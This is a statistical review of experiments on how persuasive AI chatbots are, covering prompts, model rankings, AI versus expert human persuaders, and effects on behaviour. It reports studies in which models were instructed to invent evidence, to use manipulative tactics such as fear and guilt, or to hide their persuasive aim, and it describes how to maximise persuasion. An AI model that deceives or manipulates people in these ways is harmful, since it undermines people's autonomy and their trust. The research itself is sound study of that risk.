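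**Training for persuasion.** The researchers used a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change the participant's attitude most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which added only 0.26 points (90% interval −0.10 to 0.62). That result passes an equivalence test with a bound of 1 point, which is good evidence that this kind of imitation adds little.

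With commercial models, the reward model had an estimated effect of −0.08 points in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the second experiment had only about 4,050 people in this comparison. If the true effect was 0.63 points, it had about a 25% chance of finding a significant effect. The reward model also chose from 20 candidate replies in the third experiment, compared with 12 in the second, which may have made it more effective.

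**Model size.** Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by the computation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The gain of 1.59 points is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters in the 2024 experiment with written messages.

The 1,600 people per group in the table would be enough to compare two models that differ by 1.59 points, but not to show that model size caused the difference. Grok-3 probably took more than ten times as much computation to train as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, yet it was 2.7 points less persuasive. Estimating the effect of size requires many models, preferably ones that received the same post-training. The gain was 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25) among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, and 0.32 points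 (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models with their developers' own post-training.

**Personalisation.** The researchers tested several personalisation methods, from adding a participant's explanation of their views to the prompt to training the reward model on personal data. The 11 separate estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points, and four were significant. A study with only one of these estimates could have concluded that personalisation works or that it does not, depending on the estimate. Even with 1,000 people per group and adjustment for earlier attitudes, a study would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.43 points, and significant estimates would be about four times too large on average.

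### The eight prompts compared

The next table shows how many points more or less persuasive each prompt was than the basic one.

| Prompt | First experiment, chat 1 | First experiment, chat 2 | Second experiment | Third experiment | Combined (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.41 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Free choice of tactics | 1.29 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) |
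| Debate | 1.97 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) |
| What similar people think | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) |
| Moral values | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) |
| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) |

Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values were significantly less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive, but both still changed minds. The basic prompt moved people by 8.34 points compared with the control group, so deep canvassing moved them by nearly 7. The information prompt moved them by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt.

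Very little of the information prompt's lead is due to chance. After removing sampling noise, the eight prompts' effects had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, while the standard error of each prompt's average was about 0.16 points. Shrinking the estimates to correct for picking the highest of the eight therefore reduces the information prompt's advantage over the average prompt by only about 2%.

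A single round could still have given a different ranking. In the first chat, the debate prompt came out 0.56 points ahead of the information prompt, even though about 2,800 people received each. The standard error of that difference was nearly half a point, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the changing results of deep canvassing. If its true disadvantage were the same in all four rounds, estimates that vary as much as these, which range from −0.68 to −3.47, would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The combined interval assumes a constant effect, so it overstates how precisely the results predict what deep canvassing would do in another experiment. The four estimates for the information prompt are compatible with a constant effect (P = 0.13), but four rounds are too few to rule out moderate variation.

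The advantage of the information prompt also depends on the model. In the third experiment, it made GPT-4.5 about 5.0 points more persuasive than the other prompts did, compared with 1.8 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a difference of 3.15 points (interval 1.35 to 4.94). The second experiment found a similar difference of 2.53 points, but with a wider interval (−0.84 to 5.91) because this comparison included about 2,700 people instead of 10,500. The average advantage of 2.29 points therefore depends on the mix of models in these experiments, and Chen and colleagues later found no consistent advantage with other models.

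#### One wording for each tactic

Each tactic had only one wording, and another might have done better or worse.

Suppose the effects of different wordings of the same tactic had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Comparing one wording of each of two tactics would add an error of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 points, whatever the number of participants. The information prompt beat the free-choice prompt by 0.92 points, with a standard error of about 0.23. Including the wording error raises the standard error to about 0.48, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. If the standard deviation between wordings were 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.9 to 3.7 points. The experiments can't show which standard deviation is more realistic, because they never tested two wordings of the same tactic.

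The instructions also differed in ways other than their central idea. Deep canvassing begins with questions about the person's views, which left less time for arguments in conversations that averaged seven turns. The storytelling prompt had the model begin with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which people may find odd or unconvincing from a chatbot. The information prompt combined requests for new facts, simple explanations, specific studies and answers to common misconceptions, so its success does not show which of these helped.

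To check whether the models followed the prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how strongly each tactic appeared in 1,000 conversations. The intended tactic received the highest average score for every prompt, but no human checked these ratings. The researchers also noted that storytelling and deep canvassing may work better when people use them, for example because people seem more empathic than an AI. The results therefore apply to AI models given these prompts and do not show which tactics human campaigners should use.

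### Factual claims and persuasion

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the AI's messages and found 466,769. Prompts that led to more claims were usually more persuasive. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages for each prompt, which the computer had assigned at random, rather than individual conversations. This avoided a source of bias, because an interested participant may talk for longer, hear more claims and also be easier to persuade, even if the claims themselves have no effect. Comparing individual conversations would mix the effect of the claims with the effect of the participant's interest.

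This is still weaker evidence than the comparison of the prompts themselves, because the experiment randomly assigned whole prompts, which differed in many ways besides the number of claims. A prompt might have succeeded partly by making the AI more confident, clearer or quicker to answer objections. There were also only eight prompts, so the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.09 to 0.99 despite the large number of conversations.

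The third experiment shows that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debate prompt produced 12.8 claims per conversation and the prompt about what similar people think produced 12.0, but the debate prompt was 2.1 points more persuasive. The basic prompt produced 4.3 claims and was still 0.9 points more persuasive than the prompt about similar people. A stronger test would randomly assign the number of facts (say, 5, 10 or 20) that the same model uses to make the same case, and keep the length and style as similar as possible.

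When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, the researchers told one model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive. Its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28. But the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about how persuasive a much more dishonest AI could be.

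### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best available combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. Picking the combination with the highest result would have overestimated this. In the second experiment, the commercial models alone were tested in 96 combinations, with about 42 conversations each. If all 96 had been equally persuasive, the highest-scoring one would have appeared about 6 points better than average by chance.

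Cross-fitting avoids this by using different data to choose the winners and to measure them. The researchers divided the conversations into parts and set one part aside. They trained a statistical model called a random forest on the rest to predict attitude change from the experiment, the AI model, its training, the prompt and the use of personal information. They then predicted the results for the part they had set aside, and repeated the process until every conversation had a prediction that did not depend on its own outcome.

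Finally, they selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much the participants had changed their minds. They excluded the first chat because it covered different issues. A combination whose effect had been inflated by chance in the training data might still be selected, but that inflation would not carry over to the new conversations. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. With only 500 conversations, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.5 points to either side.

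In the third experiment, the information prompt alone did almost as well as combining everything. Its effect was 15.5 points with GPT-4.5 and 15.4 with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, averaged over conversations with and without personalisation and the reward model. Most of the gain from combining everything therefore seems to come from using a persuasive model and telling it to present facts.

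Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, the 500 conversations had an effect of 26.1 points. (The accepted manuscript also describes this as 74.3% above the average of 15.2 points, which would make it 26.5.) The best combinations increased the effect by about 70% both among these opponents and among all participants, so the figure for opponents is high mainly because they moved further in all kinds of conversations.

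Cross-fitting protects only against luck within these experiments. The conversations used to choose the best combination and those used to measure its effect came from the same experiments, with the same pool of participants and a limited set of AI models. Testing whether that combination would also perform best in another country or with newer models requires new data.

### Paid volunteers and real elections

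The participants were paid volunteers from the UK. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education, then repeated their analysis of model size, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for traits the census doesn't measure, such as willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

The researchers argue that differences between tactics are more likely to hold elsewhere than the size of the average effect. This is reasonable if other people are only less attentive than the participants, because all the effects would then shrink together. The argument would fail if different tactics appeal to different people. Someone with little patience for facts might leave a conversation full of them but stay for a story, and such people are probably rare among those who choose to take paid surveys.

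In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. In all three countries, talking with the AI moved people toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

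The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by only 0.85 points, so an AI conversation could exceed that and still have a much smaller effect than conversations about policies.

Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the AI in the UK experiments was prompted not to reveal its goal. The election results therefore show that AI persuasion does not depend on hiding the attempt, though not how many voters would choose to have such a conversation during a campaign.

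Comparing tactics in an election would probably take more people than comparing them on policies. Suppose a conversation moves candidate preference by 3 points and the information prompt again adds 27%, or 0.8 points. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment, detecting that difference would take nearly 10,000 people per prompt, about 12 times as many as in the UK experiments on policy issues.

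## Whether the rankings of models and tactics repeat in other studies

In the 2025 UK experiments, one team wrote the prompts, recruited the participants and chose the models. Studies by other teams, in other countries and on other subjects, can show which results depended on those choices. AI usually persuaded people in these studies too, but the rankings of models and tactics changed with the prompt, the issue and the way researchers measured opinions.

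### Seven models in two American experiments

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment with 12,988 Americans in August 2025 and another with 6,157 in November. Both experiments were about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In August, the AI always argued for the tuition policy and against the wage rise. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved support in the direction it argued, with standard errors in brackets.

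| Model (August) | Tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |

The standard errors in brackets are for comparisons with the control group. For comparisons between two models, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points on one issue and 1.1 on the average of both. Two models must therefore differ by about 2.2 points on that average for the difference to be significant, and no two neighbours in the ranking are that far apart. Claude leads Gemini by 1.7 points, Gemini leads Grok by 1.8, and Grok leads GPT-4.1 by 0.4. Claude's leads over the two weakest models, Grok and GPT-4.1, are significant, at 3.4 and 3.8 points.

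The order also depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 comes last in the table when the two issues are averaged, but on the original five-point agreement scale it ties with Gemini for second and Grok comes last.

In November, the AI argued against whatever view the participant already held, which created four combinations of issue and side.

| Model (November) | For tuition | Against tuition | For wage rise | Against wage rise | Pooled |
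|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 (2.3) | 7.1 (2.3) | 20.1 (3.9) | 16.2 (1.5) | 18.7 (5.1) |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 (2.3) | 9.1 (2.3) | 17.5 (3.8) | 14.0 (1.5) | 15.6 (2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 (2.2) | 5.2 (2.4) | 15.2 (3.9) | 13.4 (1.5) | 14.7 (4.2) |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 (2.2) | 4.9 (2.3) | 13.3 (3.6) | 10.2 (1.6) | 11.8 (3.0) |

Claude led Grok by 6.9 points. Comparing the two models within each of the four combinations and then averaging gives a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so by that calculation Claude clearly beat Grok. The pooled column's errors are so large that even this lead could be chance, but that is mainly because the combinations differ so much from one another, and that variation affects all the models. Grok also came last in all four combinations on both measures. If the models were equally persuasive, one of them would come last in all four only about once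 in 64 experiments.

Claude's lead over GPT-5 is much less certain. It comes mostly from one of the four combinations, persuading opponents of the tuition policy to support it. In the other three, Claude led by only about 1 point on average, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to tell which was more persuasive, and Gemini's lead over Grok was borderline significant after correction for six pairwise comparisons.

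The side argued made more difference than the model used. Claude's effect was more than four times as large when it argued for the tuition policy as when it argued against it. The two groups of listeners started with different opinions and may have differed in how easily they changed their minds, so this doesn't show that the liberal argument was stronger.

#### The comparison with campaign advertisements

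In August, some participants watched a 43-second campaign video supporting the tuition policy instead of talking with an AI. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Chen and colleagues concluded that these models had surpassed real campaign advertisements. The difference is far larger than chance would produce, but it comes from a single video. An advertisement 50% more effective than this one would have matched the chatbots, and the campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed suggest that such advertisements are not unusual. The chatbots also had up to 500 seconds with each person, compared with the video's 43.

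The minimum wage comparison is even weaker, because participants saw a blank page instead of the video due to a technical fault. The researchers moved these people to the control group and took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study, where it was 9.7 points. After reweighting that study to resemble the new sample, they estimated an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Even without the reweighting, the chatbots' effect would be 3.9 points larger than the advertisement's, with a standard error of about 1.7 for the difference.

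### The dispute over the information prompt

In the UK experiments, telling a model to argue with facts made it 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Chen and colleagues reused that information prompt and compared it with a plain prompt of their own. The information prompt had no overall advantage, and it made both GPT models substantially less persuasive. The next table shows the effect of the information prompt minus that of the plain prompt.

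| Model | Change in support (percentage points) | Change on five-point scale (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +0.12 |
| Grok 4 (August) | +0.8 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.4 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.9 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | −2.3 | +0.06 |
| Grok 4 (November) | +3.3 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5 | −9.4 | −0.24 |

#### Whether GPT's loss exceeds chance

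GPT-4.1 raised support by 17.1 points with the plain prompt and 12.7 points with the information prompt. The difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a P value of about 0.007, or 0.03 after correction for testing four models. On the five-point scale, the P value is about 0.02 and the difference is not significant after correction, so this experiment alone would leave some doubt about whether the plain prompt is more persuasive.

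In the November experiment, GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt in all four combinations of issue and side, on both measures. The published standard errors for single prompts are barely larger than those for whole models, which seems too small given that each prompt's estimate rests on half as many people. A more cautious calculation puts the average loss at about 8 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is still far more than chance would be likely to produce.

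The loss was large enough to move GPT-5 from the most persuasive of the four models in November to the least. Its effect was 20.4 points with the plain prompt and 11.0 points with the information prompt.

#### Whether the pooled result rules out the earlier advantage

Averaged over both experiments, the information prompt moved about half a percentage point fewer people than the basic prompt (95% interval roughly −2 to 1). In the UK, it had been 27% more persuasive. The same proportional gain here would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is well outside the interval.

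That comparison isn't quite fair, because a shift along a scale can leave the number of supporters unchanged. The five-point scale is closer to the UK measure. If one step counts as 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the information prompt had an average advantage of about 1 point, with an interval from roughly 0 to 2. The UK estimate of 2.29 is just outside that interval. The American data suggest that the advantage is smaller for this mix of models, but not necessarily zero.

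They provide much less evidence about models in general. The eight results in the table average 0.9 points after conversion, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Treating them as a sample from a wider range of models gives an interval from about −2.0 to 3.7 points, which easily includes the UK result. More participants would barely narrow this interval, since most of its width comes from differences between models. Without the two GPT models, the average advantage would be 2.6 points, close to the UK estimate. This calculation excludes the unfavourable cases after the results were known, so it can't confirm the original finding, but it shows how much the dispute depends on one company's models.

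#### Possible explanations

The version of the model probably matters, because OpenAI's models don't all respond badly to facts. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, were the most persuasive of all with this prompt.

The prompts used for comparison also differed. In the American experiments, the plain prompt asked for concise replies in plain text, while the information prompt set no limit on length or format, so the tactic and the style of the replies changed together. Long replies could be a handicap in these experiments because the survey moved people on after 500 seconds, whereas conversations in the UK averaged nine minutes. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models, and the people talking to it wrote the least. A technical fault prevented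 the August experiment from saving its conversations, so nobody can check whether GPT-4.1 had the same problem.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by having another model rate 4,790 conversations from November for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging people to act, for example by contacting a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this most with the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest action because the person already agrees. In one published example, the chatbot does so right after saying that it and the person are "on the same page". The information prompt also made GPT-5 hedge more, which could have made it less persuasive, though human and AI ratings of hedging agreed poorly.

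The information prompt's advantage may also depend on the issue. On the five-point scale, it was 0.05 to 0.06 steps on the minimum wage in both experiments, and 0.03 or less on tuition. The UK experiments covered 707 issues, so a tactic that fails on a few of them could still do best on average. Two issues are too few to estimate how much the advantage varies between issues.

The difference in country is the least convincing explanation on its own, because Claude and Grok also did better with the information prompt in the United States. Lin and colleagues also found that AI became less persuasive when they forbade it to use facts, although Chen and colleagues point out that this ban could make a model worse in general. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning both teams' comparison prompts and the information prompt to the same models, with the same time limit, in both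 countries.

### Policy, finance and health in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). It ran nine experiments, three in each country. Participants discussed a public policy in one, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund in another, and chose between two invented food supplements in the third.

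Two versions of the AI had the same hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other was not given those instructions and was told not to deceive. The control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the results measure how much more persuasive the AI was than a one-sided text. The measured effects would probably be larger against a neutral control group.

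The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the AI's position moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The table compares the cards with the AI instructed to manipulate.

| Subject | Participants | Strengthened: cards / AI | Odds ratio | Flipped: cards / AI | Odds ratio |
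|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3,603 | 47% / 56% | 1.46 | 31% / 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance | 3,309 | 17% / 49% | 4.76 | 35% / 65% | 3.44 |
| Health | 3,189 | 58% / 59% | 1.04 | 46% / 55% | 1.42 |

The AI's odds ratio was highest in finance and lowest in health, and these differences are much too large to be due to chance. But the share of people whose beliefs the AI strengthened was lowest in finance, and the odds ratio was high there because the cards did so badly. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the pattern. Those in the health task looked like reviews from a focus group, while those in the finance task looked like the views of analysts. With one task per subject, the experiments can't separate the effects of subject and task.

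The effect of manipulative tactics also varied by subject. On policy, the AI used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies with manipulative instructions and 8.8% without them, but it strengthened similar shares of beliefs (56% and 55%). The 95% interval for the difference in beliefs strengthened is about −4 to 6 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible. On health, the AI strengthened 59% of beliefs with manipulative instructions and 50% without them, and it flipped 55% with them and 41% without. Without the instructions, it strengthened fewer health beliefs than the cards did.

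Results also differed between the three countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other countries, 22 were significant, compared with five of 12 between the UK and the US. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings about manipulation from one place may not apply in another. But these tests combine people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants changed their minds or took action at different rates, not that the AI affected them differently. Some of the material, including the policies, also differed between countries.

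Comparing the AI's effect between countries would require testing an interaction between country and condition. For strengthened beliefs about policy, each country had only about 220 eligible people per condition, so the test would have 80% power only if the AI's odds ratio were about twice as large in one country as in another.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The broadest ranking compares AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments comparing the two on ten UK policies, with 16,088 conversations in total. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online participants to world champion debaters, and the best could win £1,000. The six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all given the information prompt.

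| Human persuaders | Persuaders | Conversations | Effect in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

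Each group had about 1,000 conversations, but the average for canvassers rests on 19 people from one company. As with messages, more conversations with the same 19 people would not show how good other canvassers are. The analysis allowed for differences in skill and estimated them to be small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across groups. If the true figure were 3 points, the interval for AI's lead over canvassers would widen from about ±1.6 to ±2.1 points. AI would still be clearly ahead of canvassers like these, but the results don't show how it would compare with experienced salespeople or politicians.

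The order among the human groups is much less certain. Tournament winners, canvassers and uncoached debaters were within 1.4 points of one another, too close for these samples to rank them reliably. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may have helped considerably or not at all.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that none of 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded AI's average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates use shrinkage, which pulls each persuader's result toward the group average. An elite debater had about 18 conversations. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 16 points after adjustment, as in the 2025 experiments, the standard error of a debater's average is 3.7 points. If the true standard deviation between persuaders is 0.7 points, shrinkage then moves the estimate about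 97% of the way to the group average, so even an exceptionally persuasive debater would probably get an estimate close to that average.

Without shrinkage, three of the 318 human persuaders were significantly better than AI. The researchers point out that chance would produce about 16 such results, but that figure assumes that all the persuaders were really as persuasive as AI. If they were all as good as their group's average instead, chance would produce about one or fewer. The three results are at most weak evidence that a few people can match AI, and testing this would require many more conversations with those three persuaders.

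AI's lead depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, which rules out a difference of 2 points in either direction.

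The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims had larger effects. This fits the idea that information persuades, but it does not settle the dispute over the information prompt, because every AI that argued for a policy in these experiments had that prompt. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so their effects are hard to separate.

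In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

### What a meta-analysis of earlier studies adds

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders or human-written messages, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (The authors use Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for sample size.)

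The search ended in May 2025, so this result covers older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates also came from single messages, where writing quickly is no advantage. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict the large lead over expert persuaders.

Studies can also differ widely even when their average effect is near zero. The meta-analysis reports an *I*² of 76%, which means that about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates is beyond what sampling error would explain.

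*I*² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how large the differences between studies are. If every study had four times as many participants, sampling error would shrink and *I*² would rise to about 93%, even though the true effects were the same. The width of the published interval implies a heterogeneity (τ) of about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points. The true difference in a new study of the same kind would then be expected to fall anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, or from a human lead of 6 points to an AI lead of 7. The average of 0.02 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular comparison.

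The meta-analysis also used Egger's test, which checks whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones. The P value was 0.018, which can be a sign of publication bias. The trim-and-fill method found no missing studies. Neither check is reliable with only 12 estimates, and the small studies also differed from the large ones in other ways. The smallest estimates came from debates with GPT-4, while three of the largest came from comparisons with campaign videos and real propaganda.

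Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the subject and the format (single message or conversation) explained the differences between studies. None had a significant effect when tested separately, but in a combined test every coefficient was significant and the three factors appeared to explain 82% of the variation. For instance, results seemed to be 0.49 standard deviations more favourable to AI in conversations than in single messages.

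The data can't support that statistical model, which estimates six coefficients from 12 results. Those results come from seven studies, each with a single combination of model family, subject and format that no other study used. The analysis is therefore effectively fitting six coefficients to seven study averages, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

The estimate for conversations is an example, because no study in the analysis compared an AI conversation with a single AI message. All the results for Claude came from conversations and all those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from single messages, so only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, in political debates and in stories about health. The analysis can separate format from subject only by estimating the difference between health and politics from studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and assuming that it was the same for GPT-4. Adding the other factors to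 the analysis also reversed the direction of the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The authors warn that the combined statistical model may be overfitted, meaning that it fits the quirks of these seven studies and would not predict the results of a new one.

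## Effects on behaviour and in everyday use

Most of the effects reported so far are changes in attitude, measured minutes after people read a message or talked with an AI. Real influence also depends on whether the effect lasts, whether it changes what people do, and how often people encounter persuasion while using a chatbot for something else. Effects are often smaller after a delay, on behaviour, and in everyday use, so studies need more participants to detect them.

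### What remains after a month

One month after the first of the 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in scale points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first chat | 8.80 (0.39) | 3.17 (0.52) | 36% |
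| Conversation, second chat | 8.99 (0.29) | 3.75 (0.44) | 42% |
| 200-word message | 6.05 (0.56) | 3.00 (0.76) | 50% |

The standard errors grew by a third to a half, even though the table compares the same people at both times. People's views drift over a month for reasons unrelated to the AI, so their original answers predict the later ones less well, and adjusting for them removes less noise.

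For the first chat, detecting the remaining effect takes (8.80/3.17)² × (0.52/0.39)² ≈ 14 times as many people as detecting the immediate one. The published degrees of freedom imply that only about two-thirds of participants answered the second survey, so a researcher has to recruit about 20 times as many people to allow for dropout.

Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. Suppose the third who didn't return had initially moved as far as everyone else. The average effect after a month would be about 2.1 points if they had since gone back to their old views, and about 5.1 if they had kept the whole effect. A larger sample with the same dropout rate wouldn't narrow that range.

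The advantage of conversation over a written message faded faster than the effect of either one. It was 2.9 points immediately and about 0.1 points a month later, a statistically significant decline (P = 0.019). The later estimate has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so conversation may still have had a modest advantage. But researchers can't assume a ranking of treatments stays the same over time.

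Comparing tactics after a month would take far more recruits, even if their ranking stayed the same. If the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt faded to 40% of its original size, detecting it would take about 14,000 recruits per prompt instead of 770.

Longer follow-ups have found further decline. In the comparison with expert human persuaders, about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Another example is a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of a chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account.

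The persuasive version's effect on attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations while it was in use, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. The four estimates from weeks five to eight ranged from 0.06 to 0.08, and only the one from week seven was significant. With standard errors of about 0.04, the estimates are consistent with a slow decline.

### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The ten petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

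About 80% of participants talked with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign, and the rest discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Anyone who then wanted to sign had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The last column of the table uses the usual sample-size formula for 80% power. For yes-or-no outcomes, it assumes the largest possible standard deviation, 50 percentage points. For clicks, the published P value implies a standard deviation of about 34.

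| Outcome | Effect of the AI conversation | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition, second experiment | 19.7 percentage points | 100 |
| Signing the petition, first experiment | 12.8 percentage points | 240 |
| Leaving a donation with the organisation instead of switching to another charity | 11.3 percentage points | 310 |
| Giving the organisation 25p that the researchers provided | 6.1 percentage points | 1,050 |
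| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 clicks | 3,400 |

In the second experiment, the AI increased signing by at least 0.39 standard deviations and support for the petition by 0.15. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Supporters who haven't signed have little room to become more supportive, but they can easily add their signature.

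The effect on clicking is much less certain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. All these actions were small and took place in the same paid session as the conversation, so the results don't show whether AI could get people to volunteer or vote weeks later.

#### Whether the same tactics work

In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across the eight tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

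The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they rest on 15 and 8 data points despite the thousands of participants. Their 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Noise in the signing rates also pulls the first correlation toward zero. Each combination had only about 430 people, so its signing rate had a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points.

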